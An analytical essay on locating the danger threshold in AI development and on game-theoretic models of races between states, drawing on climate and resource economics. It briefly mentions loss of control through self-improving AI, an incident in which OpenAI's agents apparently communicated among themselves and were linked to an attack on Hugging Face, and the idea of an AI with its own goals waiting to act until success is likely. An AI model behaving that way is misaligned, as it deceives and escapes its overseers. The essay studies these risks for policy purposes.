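Company leaders tend to think that careful development can continue. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He believes that people can build AI safely, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports, however, that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned of new dangers from faster progress and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. These leaders have seen systems that outside researchers haven't, but they run or work for companies that profit from continuing development.

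Others place the threshold at the full automation of AI research. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described machines improving their own design. Amodei partly agrees. He describes a spectrum from AI making chips calculate more efficiently, which is routine, to AI building its successor with no human intervention or understanding, which he thinks no company should allow. Anthropic warns that the rare faults in today's models could compound as each model builds the next, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. On this view, the threshold depends less on how clever a system is than on whether people still take part in making the next one. But their part might be reduced to approving results they no longer have time to check.

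Sceptics doubt that full automation is near, that it would be dangerous, or both. The Decoder reports that a growing number of AI researchers consider the large companies' reliance on language models a dead end. Owen and Bye say AI is far from automating its own research, although they also call recent progress exceptionally fast. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who found "some marketing" in Anthropic's June publication, along with much sincere belief.

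Anthropic admits that making models larger might not give them good research judgement, and that chips or electricity could run short, though it thinks a stall is unlikely. It also argues against sudden danger on the grounds that the outside world will still move slowly. Even a brilliant AI would have to wait decades to learn the effects of taking a drug for decades. This argument reassures someone who worries about how quickly society will change, but it has little bearing on whether a laboratory can control its own systems.

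Much of the public argument is about when AI will reach particular capabilities, which is a separate question from where the threshold lies. Cotra and Epoch's researchers differ sharply over how close AI is to automating research, but they do not necessarily disagree about how dangerous full automation would be. Lifland and Amodei both treat full automation as a possibility for the next few years, yet they disagree about whether developers can safely keep going towards it. A sceptic who thinks full automation is 20 years away may still think it would be dangerous when it came, so officials would be wrong to count that forecast as support for a high threshold.

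Forecasts of dates have also been unreliable. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's central estimate of 2. Another forecaster, Benjamin Todd, extending the trend in Anthropic's data, expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Faster progress than expected leaves a government less time to prepare, but only evidence about whether safeguards work on more capable systems is a reason to change its estimate of the level at which danger starts.

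### Turning the disagreement into a range

A government can make these views comparable by asking every adviser which readings on the markers would indicate a 5 per cent and a 50 per cent chance that people lose control. The question has to specify the safeguards in place and the access that the AI has. The answers give a range of possible positions for the threshold. The government can then look for the lower edge of that range, the lowest level at which the chance of having crossed the threshold is more than it will tolerate.

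Suppose a government at capability level 3 has ten advisers whom it trusts equally. Three put the threshold at level 4, four at level 8 and three at level 13. The chance that the threshold lies at or below level 4 is then 30 per cent, and the chance that it lies at or below level 8 is 70 per cent. If the government will tolerate at most a 5 per cent chance of losing control, the lower edge is level 4, and the government should not advance to that level.

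The average of the ten estimates, 8.3, makes level 7 look safer than it is. With the stakes from the first section's example, where each step gains 1 unit and loss of control loses 100, going from level 3 to level 7 would gain 4 units and carry an expected loss of 30. The average would also rise to 11.3 if the three sceptics raised their estimate from 13 to 23, even though the case for danger at level 4 had not changed. The median, here 8, would not move in that case, but it would also stay at 8 if the three most worried advisers lowered their estimate to a level the government had already passed.

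Surveys of experts have the same defect. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* notes that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5 per cent. Yet between 38 and 51 per cent of more than 2,700 researchers surveyed saw at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes such as a permanent loss of control. The outcomes differ somewhat, but a government that heard only the median would not learn how many experts think the danger is at least twice as high. Such surveys also do not locate the threshold, because they measure how likely people think a catastrophe is, not which systems would cause it.

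Looking for a lower edge lets one alarmist drag the estimate down. Among ten equally trusted advisers, each carries a weight of 10 per cent, so any one of them could stop a government that tolerates only a 5 per cent risk. To prevent this, officials should weight advisers by the quality of their reasons: how they think control would fail, what evidence they have, and what would change their minds. Officials should also check whether several advisers are relying on the same evidence, such as METR's assessment of Anthropic, because their estimates would then not be independent.

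In late 2026 the range is very wide, with no clear upper edge because some sceptics doubt that there is a threshold at all. METR found that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, which suggests that the lower edge was above those models, at least as Anthropic was using them. The lower edge could plausibly be the point where AI carries out nearly all AI research and people only choose the direction and judge the results. Anthropic thinks it is probably already heading there.

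## Working out how far rivals will go

A government that has settled on a range for the danger threshold still has to predict how far its rivals will go, because the state that goes furthest sets the risk for everyone. A small model with invented numbers helps. It is simpler than the published models of AI races and assumes that both rivals have the same beliefs about where the threshold is.

### Two states and a known threshold

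In a hypothetical race, two states start at 0 on a capability scale that runs from 0 to 100. They advance one unit at a time, and each can see how far the other has got. Each unit of lead is worth 1 to the leader and −1 to its rival. If either state crosses the danger threshold, the race ends and both lose 40.

Suppose both states know that the threshold is at 50. Every unit below that is safe, so both states take them all, either to get ahead or to avoid falling behind. At 49, a state could gain 1 by going on, but it would lose 40, so both stop there. Neither has gained a lead or run any risk. Racing to the edge does no harm in this case because both states know exactly where to stop.

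### The same race with an unknown threshold

Now suppose the states know only that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range with an upper edge B. The hazard is the chance that the next step crosses the threshold, given that earlier steps did not. From a shared position x inside the range, B − x units remain and the threshold is equally likely to be at any of them, so the hazard of a one-unit step is 1/(B − x). The step gains a state 1 but carries an expected loss of 40/(B − x), so advancing is worthwhile as long as more than 40 units of the range remain.

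If the range runs from 35 to 65, both states advance safely to 35 and stop there. Only 30 units of the range remain, so advancing one more would bring an expected loss of 1.33 for a gain of 1. Each later unit is more dangerous still, so continuing would not make up the loss.

If the range runs from 0 to 100, the first unit has a hazard of 1 per cent and an expected loss of 0.4. At 50 the hazard is 2 per cent and the expected loss is 0.8, still less than the gain. The expected loss equals the gain at 60, where both states stop if they have not already crossed the threshold. The chance that they cross it on the way is 60 per cent, so each has an expected loss of 24, and neither ends up ahead.

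The average position of the threshold is 50 in both cases. The table adds some other ranges with the same average.

| Where the threshold may lie | Where both states stop | Chance of crossing it | Expected loss for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| 35 to 65 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 to 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 to 75 | 35 | 20% | 8 |
| 10 to 90 | 50 | 50% | 20 |
| 0 to 100 | 60 | 60% | 24 |

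A little uncertainty about the threshold makes the states stop earlier than they would if they knew it. Once the range in which they believe it lies is more than 40 units wide, further uncertainty makes them bolder. An observer who saw both states halt at 35 could not tell whether they had run no risk or a 20 per cent risk without knowing that range.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, derive the same kind of dividing line for countries that must cut emissions to avoid a climate catastrophe. The line is each country's loss from the catastrophe divided by what it saves by cutting one unit less. With a loss of €15 and a saving of €0.95, that comes to 15.8 units. If the range of possible tipping points is narrower, each country does best to do its share, provided the others do theirs. If it is wider, each does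 better by leaving the effort to others, even though all would prefer to avoid the catastrophe. Groups of students who played this as a game for money behaved much as the theory predicts.

Uncertainty about the size of the catastrophe does not have this effect. If the racing states thought they were equally likely to lose 20 or 60 by crossing, the expected loss from each unit would be the same as before, and they would stop in the same places.

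### Why wide uncertainty invites more steps

If the states are sure that the threshold lies somewhere in the range, crossing the whole range is certain to be fatal. If that risk is spread evenly over 30 units, each unit carries about 3.3 per cent of it, enough to deter a state that would gain 1 from taking the unit and lose 40 if it crossed the threshold. Over 100 units, the risk per unit falls to 1 per cent, which is too low to deter that state. If it judges each unit separately, it can take 60 of them because each seems worthwhile, and run a 60 per cent risk of ruin.

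Planning the whole route in advance would not help, because the states would again face a prisoner's dilemma. A state whose rival stayed at 0 would also plan to go to 60. On average it would gain about 42 units of lead, since the race might end early, and lose 24 from the risk of catastrophe, for a net gain of about 18. Its rival would lose about 66. If both went to 60, each would lose 24, and if both stayed at 0, neither would lose anything.

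When the range is more than 40 units wide, the stopping point depends only on its upper edge. If the states learned that everything up to 35 was safe but still thought the threshold could be as high as 100, they would stop at 60 as before, although their risk would fall to 38 per cent. If they thought the threshold could be as high as 120, they would stop at 80. Rivals who believe in such a wide range act on the highest plausible threshold, not the lowest as a cautious government would. A government trying to predict a rival should therefore find out what the rival's most optimistic advisers believe, even if it thinks they are wrong.

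### Why matching a rival adds no risk

Suppose one state has reached 55, the other is at 40, and nothing has gone wrong. If crossing the threshold has immediate effects, the threshold must be above 55. The state behind can therefore take 15 more units and catch up without any danger. Tsur and Zemel (2012) make the same point in *Dynamic and stochastic analysis of environmental and natural resources* about a resource that collapses if its stock falls below an unknown level. The hazard is zero as long as the stock stays within levels it has already reached.

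The same holds when both states move at once. If a rival is going to take the next unit anyway, a state adds nothing to the risk by taking it too, and it avoids falling behind. So any advance by one state gives the other a reason to follow.

A far-sighted state might see no point in leading if it expects its rival to match each advance immediately. Another advance would bring no advantage and still add risk, so both states would do best to stay where they are. This restraint depends on each state matching the other quickly and visibly. But AI companies keep their strongest models to themselves for a time, so a government may expect to benefit from a lead before its rival catches up.

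Matching is also less safe in practice than in the model, because a state with poor safeguards could lose control at a level its rival had passed safely. A government hurrying to catch up has probably had less time to work on its safeguards.

In the model, it is always worth following a rival that goes on, so each state will stop only if it trusts the other to stop. When the threshold is known, this takes very little trust. Each state will hold back unless it thinks the chance of its rival going on is above 97.5 per cent, because it would lose a great deal by going on alone. In the race with a range of 35 to 65, each state will hold back at 35 only if it puts that chance below 25 per cent. If each expects the other to keep going, both will carry on through the range to certain ruin. The zero risk in the table is therefore the best outcome that self-interest allows, but it is not guaranteed.

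### When an unknown threshold supports caution

*Threatening thresholds?* (Diekert 2017), the most thorough study of this problem with several users, gives more reason for hope. It considers people who share a reservoir that salt water will spoil if they draw too much. They do not know how much is too much, but they know their present use is safe. There is always an "aggressive" outcome, in which everyone takes as much as possible because everyone else is doing so. But there is often also a "cautious" one, in which the users increase their consumption at most once and then hold it there permanently.

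Even the cautious users usually take too large a step, because each keeps all the extra water it draws while everyone shares the risk. In Diekert's worked example, the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between no use and full use of the reservoir, and the users value each period at four-fifths of the one before. A sole owner who starts with no known safe level would go to about 42 per cent of full use. Two users would go to 50 per cent, and ten would use everything.

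The users become more careful as the level they know to be safe rises, because they have more to lose. Two users who already knew that 43 per cent was safe would have no reason to go further if each expected the other to stay there. Even with ten users and a 50 per cent chance that all the others will be aggressive, caution is each user's best choice over a wide range of starting levels.

The states in the AI race are bolder partly because they would lose 40 in a catastrophe whatever capability they had reached. Suppose a catastrophe would also destroy everything AI had brought them, worth 1 for each unit of capability. At a capability of 30 they would then stand to lose 70, which equals the number of units left in the range from 0 to 100, so both states would stop there instead of at 60 and their risk would be halved.

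How far this applies to AI depends on what governments want from it. Diekert's users value the water itself, and all of them can enjoy it indefinitely without drawing more. A government that mainly wants AI for medicine and economic growth is in a similar position, and the benefits it already has give it a reason to stop. If it mainly wants to be ahead, it gains nothing from a level its rival has also reached, so it has little to protect by stopping.

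A single decision-maker with no rival is usually even more cautious. *Uncertainty and Irreversibility in Groundwater Resource Management* (Tsur and Zemel, 1994) studies one manager who pumps from an aquifer that becomes useless if the water falls below an unknown level. It finds a range of water levels at which the manager should immediately stop lowering the water, although continuing would be worthwhile if the manager knew that the danger lay further down. In that range, the hazard multiplied by the value of the aquifer's future supply is greater than the gain from pumping more.

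Climate policy gives a similar result. Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Watch Your Step*, simulate a policymaker who learns about a climate threshold by watching how the system responds to each period's emissions. The possibility of tipping points lowers the best peak temperature by up to 0.5°C. These findings describe what one careful planner should do, so they apply most directly to states that have agreed to act together and are a poor guide to what rivals will do separately.

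### What safe steps teach

In the race with a range of 0 to 100, the next step becomes more dangerous after each safe one, though officials who have taken many steps without an accident may feel that it is safer. After 60 safe units, the threshold must be among the remaining 40, so the hazard of the next unit has risen from 1 per cent to 2.5 per cent. Diekert calls this kind of learning "affirmative", because a safe step confirms that one level is safe but reveals nothing about which of the remaining levels is dangerous.

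A state that planned to stop at 60 has no reason to change its mind when it gets there safely. When it made the plan, it already assumed that nothing would go wrong before 60, since otherwise the race would have ended. Tsur and Zemel make this point about resource managers, who learn as the stock falls but have no reason to revise their original plan unless the catastrophe interrupts it.

Under other beliefs about where the threshold lies, a safe step can make the next one safer. The hazard is the probability that the threshold lies within the next step, divided by the probability that earlier steps have not already crossed it. Suppose three of a government's ten equally trusted advisers expect disaster at level 4 and none expects it at level 5. Once the government has reached level 4 safely, the hazard of moving to level 5 is zero under these beliefs.

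A government may also be unsure whether AI is dangerous at all. Suppose officials think it equally likely that every unit is harmless or that each carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, so they think the threshold probably either is low or does not exist. The first unit then has a hazard of 5 per cent and an expected loss of 2, so officials who judged it by itself would not take it. After 11 safe units, the hazard is down to 2.4 per cent and the expected loss is below 1. Both keep falling with each further safe unit, so the officials never reach a point where they want to stop.

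These beliefs make a bold rival much more influential. A state that would never have started on its own can watch its rival take 11 safe units, catch up without risk and then choose to go further. Diekert excludes this case by assuming that the hazard never falls as the users advance. Someone judging whether a government will stop should therefore ask what its officials conclude from each success. If they conclude that the danger was exaggerated, the model gives no reason to expect them to stop.

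### When harm appears late

All these lessons depend on the catastrophe happening as soon as someone crosses the threshold. Liski and Salanié (2026) drop that assumption in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*. They compare the situation to skating out over thinning ice, which may crack some time before it breaks, so a skater who is still standing may already have gone too far.

"Legacy" is the probability that past steps have already triggered a catastrophe that has not yet appeared. Suppose two states rush to 60 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the threshold for catastrophe is equally likely to lie anywhere on that scale. Once the threshold is crossed, there is an even chance each year that the harm becomes visible. The legacy on arrival is 60 per cent. If both states then stop and no harm appears, it falls to 43 per cent after one year, 27 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. If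 they had reached 60 more slowly and seen no harm, the legacy on arrival would be lower because harm from earlier steps would have had more time to appear.

OpenAI linked the activity on its own network to the Hugging Face attack about ten weeks after the first messages among its agents. That delay is short compared with those in climate science, but AI can advance a good deal in ten weeks. The delay could be much longer if an AI with goals of its own waited to act until it was likely to succeed.

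Late harm also takes away the racing states' reason to stop. They halted at 60 because, having survived that far, they knew the threshold lay in the remaining 40 units, which made each further unit riskier. If they would learn the result only after the race was over, each unit would add just 1 percentage point to the chance of ruin, an expected loss of 0.4 for a gain of 1. Both states would therefore go to 100 and certainly cross the threshold. As they went further, it would become more likely that the damage was already done, so they would have less reason to hold back.

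Liski and Salanié show that this kind of fatalism can be rational, but only if pulling back would not reduce the damage from a catastrophe already on its way. A high legacy is then a reason to take the benefits while they last. If pulling back would reduce the damage, a high legacy calls for a retreat, and the planner can advance again as time passes and the worry fades. In their example of an epidemic, a government that puts a high value on saving lives locks down early so that hospitals can cope if a collapse is coming. Later it lets infections rise again, possibly beyond the level at which it first locked down.

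The same question matters for AI. A country that suspected it had already gone too far could disconnect AI from its power grid and banks. This might limit the harm, even if it didn't correct the original mistake. Governments that believe such measures would work have a reason to retreat when they are worried. Governments that expect a loss of control to be total whatever they do have less reason to retreat, and worrying them further could make them more reckless.

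When a hazard responds to events with a delay, a government's behaviour is harder to predict from its present position. Crépin and Nævdal (2020), in *Inertia Risk*, find that the best policy in such cases can depend on the route taken as well as the level reached. Tankov (2025) finds that when people can detect a tipping point only imperfectly, the best policy for cutting emissions alternates between strict and lax periods as the perceived danger rises and falls. A rival's pause may therefore be temporary even if it is sincere.

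### A larger catastrophe, and doubts about the threshold

A loss of 40 may seem far too small for a catastrophe that could ruin both states. A larger loss makes them stop earlier, because they stop when the number of units remaining equals the loss. With a range of 0 to 100, they stop at 40 if the loss is 60 and at 20 if it is 80. If the loss is 100, they do not start. This is why an uncertain government stopped at once in the earlier example, where it stood to lose 100 and the danger could fall on only ten steps.

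Greater fear reduces the chance of a catastrophe more reliably than it reduces the expected damage. Raising the loss from 40 to 60 cuts the risk from 60 to 40 per cent, but the expected loss stays at 24 because the catastrophe, though less likely, is worse. The value of a lead matters as much as the loss. If each unit of lead were worth 2, perhaps because both governments expected AI to bring lasting dominance, a loss of 80 would restrain them only as much as a loss of 40 does now.

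Doubt about whether a threshold exists weakens restraint further. Suppose both states think there is a 50 per cent chance that no threshold exists, and that if one does, it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. With a loss of 40, the hazard never rises high enough to stop them, so they go to 100 and run a 50 per cent risk of crossing the threshold. A chance of about 29 per cent that no threshold exists would be enough to make them go to 100.

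A loss of 100 would keep states from starting if they were sure the threshold existed, but it does not stop states that think there is an even chance of one. They still go to 100, and the expected loss for each is 50. The loss would have to be 200 to keep them at 0. A government that hopes fear will restrain its rival therefore needs to know how likely the rival thinks it is that a threshold exists, as well as how bad the rival thinks crossing it would be.

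## Judging whether a shared catastrophe restrains a race

Published models of AI races differ on whether fear of a shared catastrophe restrains rivals. In several, a large enough loss makes holding back a state's best policy, at least if its rival also holds back. In another, the size of the loss does not affect when states act. Most of these models replace the capability scale used above with a single choice between speed and caution, which makes their differences easier to see.

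### Trading safety for speed

Much of this work builds on a model from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its precaution level, and the highest score wins. The chance of disaster depends only on the winner's precaution level, and is 30 per cent if that level is 0.7.

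How far teams cut their precautions depends partly on their "enmity", meaning how much they would mind a rival's success. At maximum enmity, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. Two such teams, with abilities equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, both take full precautions if neither knows any team's ability, including its own, so there is no risk of disaster. If each knows only its own ability, weak teams gamble and the risk is 33 per cent. If both abilities are public, the risk is 42 per cent, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. A leader ahead by 0.3 takes precautions of only 0.3. Halving the enmity lowers these two risks to 19 and 23 per cent.

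This complicates the case for rivals opening their AI programmes to one another. But the teams in the model have made no agreement, so they learn only how close the race is, not whether a rival is keeping a promise. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

The model also cannot show whether a worse catastrophe would restrain the teams, because it fixes the value of a disaster at zero and the value of losing to a rival at zero or higher. Later models allow the catastrophe to be arbitrarily bad.

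### Holding back if the rival does

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman treat the race to superintelligence as a trust problem and score its outcomes. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these scores, a state does better to hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to do the same, so even quite unreliable inspections could give it enough confidence to hold back.

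Katzke and Futerman also show how a state that fears losing control of AI might still race. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If the US considers those outcomes equally bad, it will build. It would hold back if it put the chance of China building below 10 per cent.

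In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out how large a shared loss has to be to restrain a race. In their model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace, and one of them is certain to reach AGI first. If either accelerates, the AGI is more dangerous for both.

In an invented example, suppose that reaching AGI first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50 to 80 per cent, which is worth 2.4. If the shared harm from accelerating is below 2.4, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If it is higher, each prefers the normal pace as long as its rival does too.

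Once its rival accelerates, the shared loss no longer affects a country's choice, because both countries will suffer it anyway. The country still gains 2.4 by accelerating in reply, whether the loss is 3 or 3,000. Abraham and colleagues note that this could change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

They also consider countries that earn something from ordinary AI while they wait for AGI. Suppose the shared cost is only 1, so that a country accelerating alone would gain 1.4 when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, countries have to earn only about 0.16 more per round at the normal pace than by accelerating for both to keep to the normal pace. If the chance is 50 per cent, they have to earn 1.4 more. Restraint may therefore last while AGI is distant but fail as AGI gets close.

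A forum post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, reaches a similar result by varying the chance of catastrophe. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 per cent chance of it is enough to make mutual restraint stable, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent is enough. These figures do not depend on how bad losing the race would be, although that does affect how much a state fears being the only one to stop.

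### The cost at which a state should pause

The most detailed case for restraint is *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and colleagues. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Four quantities determine what they do:

- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser does just as well, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
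- The cost of losing control is measured against a safe win, which is worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty determines how reliably the more capable or faster state wins.

Roussel and colleagues set the chance that a state loses control of its system at 15 per cent if it races and wins, and at zero if it pauses and still wins. They base the 15 per cent on expert surveys, including an early one that put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent. Those surveys asked about advanced AI in general, not the extra danger of racing, so the figure is closer to an assumption than a measurement.

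In a winner-takes-all race between two equal states with low technological uncertainty, the model's formulas imply that a state whose rival pauses should pause too if the harm from losing control would be more than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. If its rival races, it should pause only if the harm would be more than about 8.9 times that value. The table compares these states with a pair in which the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice.

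| Cost of losing control (safe win = 1) | Two equal states | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Each does what it expects the other to do | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Each does what it expects the other to do | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues use "Preemption" for a race that neither state can risk leaving, "Trust" for the case where each copies the other, and "Safe Harmony" for the case where both pause. In "Subversion", the leader is frightened enough to pause and likely enough to win anyway, but the laggard races because the leader's pause lets it raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent.

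Greater technological uncertainty encourages restraint, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide the race and states have less to gain from racing. Doubling this uncertainty lowers the two costs for equal states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. In the previous section, by contrast, wide uncertainty about the danger threshold made states bolder, because a state unsure where the danger lies may think each step is probably safe.

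The outcome depends on how bad leaders think losing control would be compared with how good winning would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders see losing control as increasingly bad, citing open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. These are good evidence of growing concern, but they don't show whether a leader thinks losing control would be twice or ten times as bad as winning is good.

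### How the catastrophe cancels out

The finance scholar David Tan reaches the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Tan models the end of a race, when each state must decide whether to deploy AGI before its rival does. The state that deploys first pays the cost of deployment. If the AGI is safe, that state wins the prize and its rival wins little or nothing. If the AGI is not safe, both suffer the same catastrophe.

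Suppose deployment costs 8, the AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and each state would lose 100 in a catastrophe. Each state then faces an expected loss of 20 from catastrophe whichever of them deploys, so it can ignore that loss when deciding whether to go first or second. Going first is better if 80 per cent of the prize is worth more than the deployment cost of 8, which means the prize must be worth more than 10.

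But a state that goes first expects to gain overall only if the prize is worth more than 35. Tan calls the range between 10 and 35 the "suicide region". If the prize is worth 20, the state that goes first expects to lose 12, but it deploys anyway because it would expect to lose 20 if it went second.

If the loss from the catastrophe is 1,000, the suicide region covers prizes worth 10 to 260. States still deploy once the prize is worth more than 10, but they do so in many more cases where they expect to be worse off than if nobody had deployed.

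The same numbers illustrate Tan's contrast with nuclear deterrence. Between nuclear powers, waiting keeps the peace and scores about 0, but in the AGI race it scores −20. A nuclear first strike would make sense only if the prize were worth more than 35, or more than 260 if the catastrophe were scored at −1,000. A first strike therefore becomes less attractive as war becomes more destructive, but the prospect of greater destruction from AGI does not deter deployment.

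A version of the argument written for policymakers and published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, adds the claim that states consider defeat worse than a high risk of catastrophe. Cancellation doesn't depend on this claim, because even a state that feared catastrophe far more than defeat would deploy if it was sure its rival was about to deploy an equally dangerous system.

The shared catastrophe no longer cancels out of a state's decision when the state trusts its own safeguards more than its rival's. If a state thinks its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has 75 per cent, going first appears to reduce its expected loss by 5 units. It will then deploy for a prize worth only 3.75 units, and a larger catastrophe would make it even more willing to do so. Tan calls this gain the "saviour premium". By the same formula, a state that thought its rival's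 AGI was safer would be more willing to let the rival go first, though few governments are likely to think so.

Tan also predicts that a small disaster will not slow the race unless it changes what states stand to gain or lose by deploying first. Events since the break-in at Hugging Face fit this prediction so far, since the US and China have agreed to talk about AI but not to limit its capability. However, a few months is too short to test the prediction properly.

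### Whether one state's restraint lowers the risk

The models differ mainly in how much a state reduces the chance of catastrophe by holding back. In Tan's model, holding back makes no difference, because the state can only deploy first or let its rival deploy. This leaves out the possibility that neither deploys.

Suppose the prize is worth 20, as before, but the rival has only a 50 per cent chance of deploying if the first state waits. The expected loss from catastrophe is then 10 if the first state waits and 20 if it deploys. Deploying adds 10 to the expected loss for a gain of 8, so the state should wait. It should deploy only if it thinks its rival's chance of deploying is above 60 per cent. If the catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000, that threshold rises to 96 per cent. A larger catastrophe therefore restrains a state unless it is certain that its rival will deploy.

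Tan's answer is that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice countries make before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way each state should expect its rival to keep going. This is convincing if the rival is about to deploy, but less so while AGI is still some way off, when a state that waits can see what its rival does and respond. Tan's model also assumes that AGI becomes safer with more time for safety research, so both states would gain if both waited.

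In Roussel and colleagues' model, pausing slightly lowers the chance of catastrophe even when the rival is certain to race. If two equal states both race, the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent. If one pauses, it falls to 12.3 per cent, because the pausing state still has an 18 per cent chance of winning, and would win safely. But pausing also lowers that state's chance of winning safely by 24 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if losing control would be at least about 8.9 times as bad as winning is good.

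A "pause" in this model means continuing slowly and very carefully. A state that stopped altogether could not win, and its racing rival would create a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe whatever the state did. The catastrophe would then cancel out of the state's comparison between racing and stopping, exactly as it does for Tan, so stopping alone would not be justified however bad the catastrophe was.

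Restraint achieves much more if every project is dangerous, including those that lose the race. Most of these models assume that only the winner's system determines the outcome. Suppose instead that each of two projects has an independent 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that joins its rival in racing then raises the total risk from 15 to about 28 per cent. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* notes in its discussion that pausing may become the only stable outcome if a loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe. The assumption that losers are dangerous too fits accidents such as July's, which can happen at any company with capable agents and poor safeguards, but not a superintelligence that prevents anyone from building another.

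A state's restraint can also change what its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing convinces opponents that they must race too, and that no government is certain to race regardless. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival were certain to race. Much of their apparent disagreement with Tan is therefore about whether a rival's decision is still open.

A government deciding whether to restrain itself can estimate how many percentage points its restraint would take off the chance of catastrophe, multiply that by the loss a catastrophe would cause, and compare the result with what it would give up. If the loss is very large, even a small reduction in the chance can justify restraint, but restraint that doesn't reduce the chance can't be justified this way.

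### How much winning is worth

In all the models, states race harder when the winner gains more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning would bring a decisive advantage. That advantage may require a very large lead, such as being at capability level 30 when a rival is at 15. Rivals could prevent such a lead by stealing the leader's model or training their own on its answers. Recursive self-improvement might open a large gap quickly, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control.

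They therefore lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, and the score for a mutual race from 2 to 1. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these scores, a state loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back and gains 1 if its rival races, so any doubt about the rival is still a reason to race. Their argument holds only if the prize for racing alone is even smaller or the state has some influence over its rival.

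A smaller prize has a considerable effect in the other models. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7 in Roussel and colleagues' model, the costs at which equal states should pause fall from 1.6 to about 0.8 and from 8.9 to about 5.9. In the example from Tan's model, if the second state received 30 per cent of the AGI's value, the prize would have to be worth 25 before anyone deployed, up from 10. If the two states shared the value equally, neither would gain by going first.

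Tan therefore proposes a treaty to share the winner's gains. With the numbers above, the second state would need to receive about 42 per cent of the gains for the states to wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two of them together. But a winner with a decisive advantage could refuse to share them. Tan also proposes a deposit that a state would forfeit if it deployed without a safety certificate. To have the same effect, the deposit would have to be twice each state's loss from the catastrophe, which Tan concedes nobody could afford.

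### When the danger depends on how far states go

In these models, the risk depends on how a state races but not on how far it goes. In Roussel and colleagues' model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk, and a state can't race up to some level of capability and then stop, which is what a government that believes in a danger threshold wants to do.

Suppose a race has ten levels and a total risk of 15 per cent. Fear of catastrophe can restrain states from the start if every level carries part of that risk, but only near the end if all of it lies above level 8. A model with a fixed risk of 15 per cent treats these two races as the same.

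Roussel and colleagues recognise that a race in stages would be more realistic. They expect that pausing would then make sense until the gain from further safety work fell below the gain from getting ahead. In another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds risks that accumulate over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

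On the capability scale from the previous section, the risk of a shared catastrophe gives a state no reason to hold back from catching up to a level its rival has reached safely, but it does give a state reason not to go further than anyone has gone, unless its rival would take the same step anyway. Fear of a shared catastrophe is therefore more likely to stop a leader from extending its lead than to stop the state behind from catching up.

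## Testing the prediction in laboratory experiments

The models in the last two sections describe what states would do if they worked out their own interests correctly, but people often misjudge theirs. Economists have therefore tested one of the main predictions, that wide uncertainty about a threshold undermines restraint, by having volunteers play a game for real money. The economists were studying climate change, but the players faced a choice similar to the one states face in an AI race.

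### How the game works

In a threshold public-goods game, each player receives some money and decides how much of it to pay into a common fund. If the payments add up to a required total, everyone keeps what they have left. If they fall short, everyone loses heavily.

For AI, each payment stands for an advantage that a state gives up by not advancing, and the required total stands for the restraint needed to stay below the danger threshold. A player who pays nothing and relies on the others is like a state that keeps advancing and hopes its rivals will stop.

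In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to 20 chips for the fund, ten at 10 cents and ten at €1. Every chip bought earned each member of the group 5 cents. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Every student also had €20 that they could not spend on chips, so nobody could lose their own money. Before buying, students proposed a total for the group and pledged how many chips they would buy themselves. Everyone saw these figures, but they were not binding.

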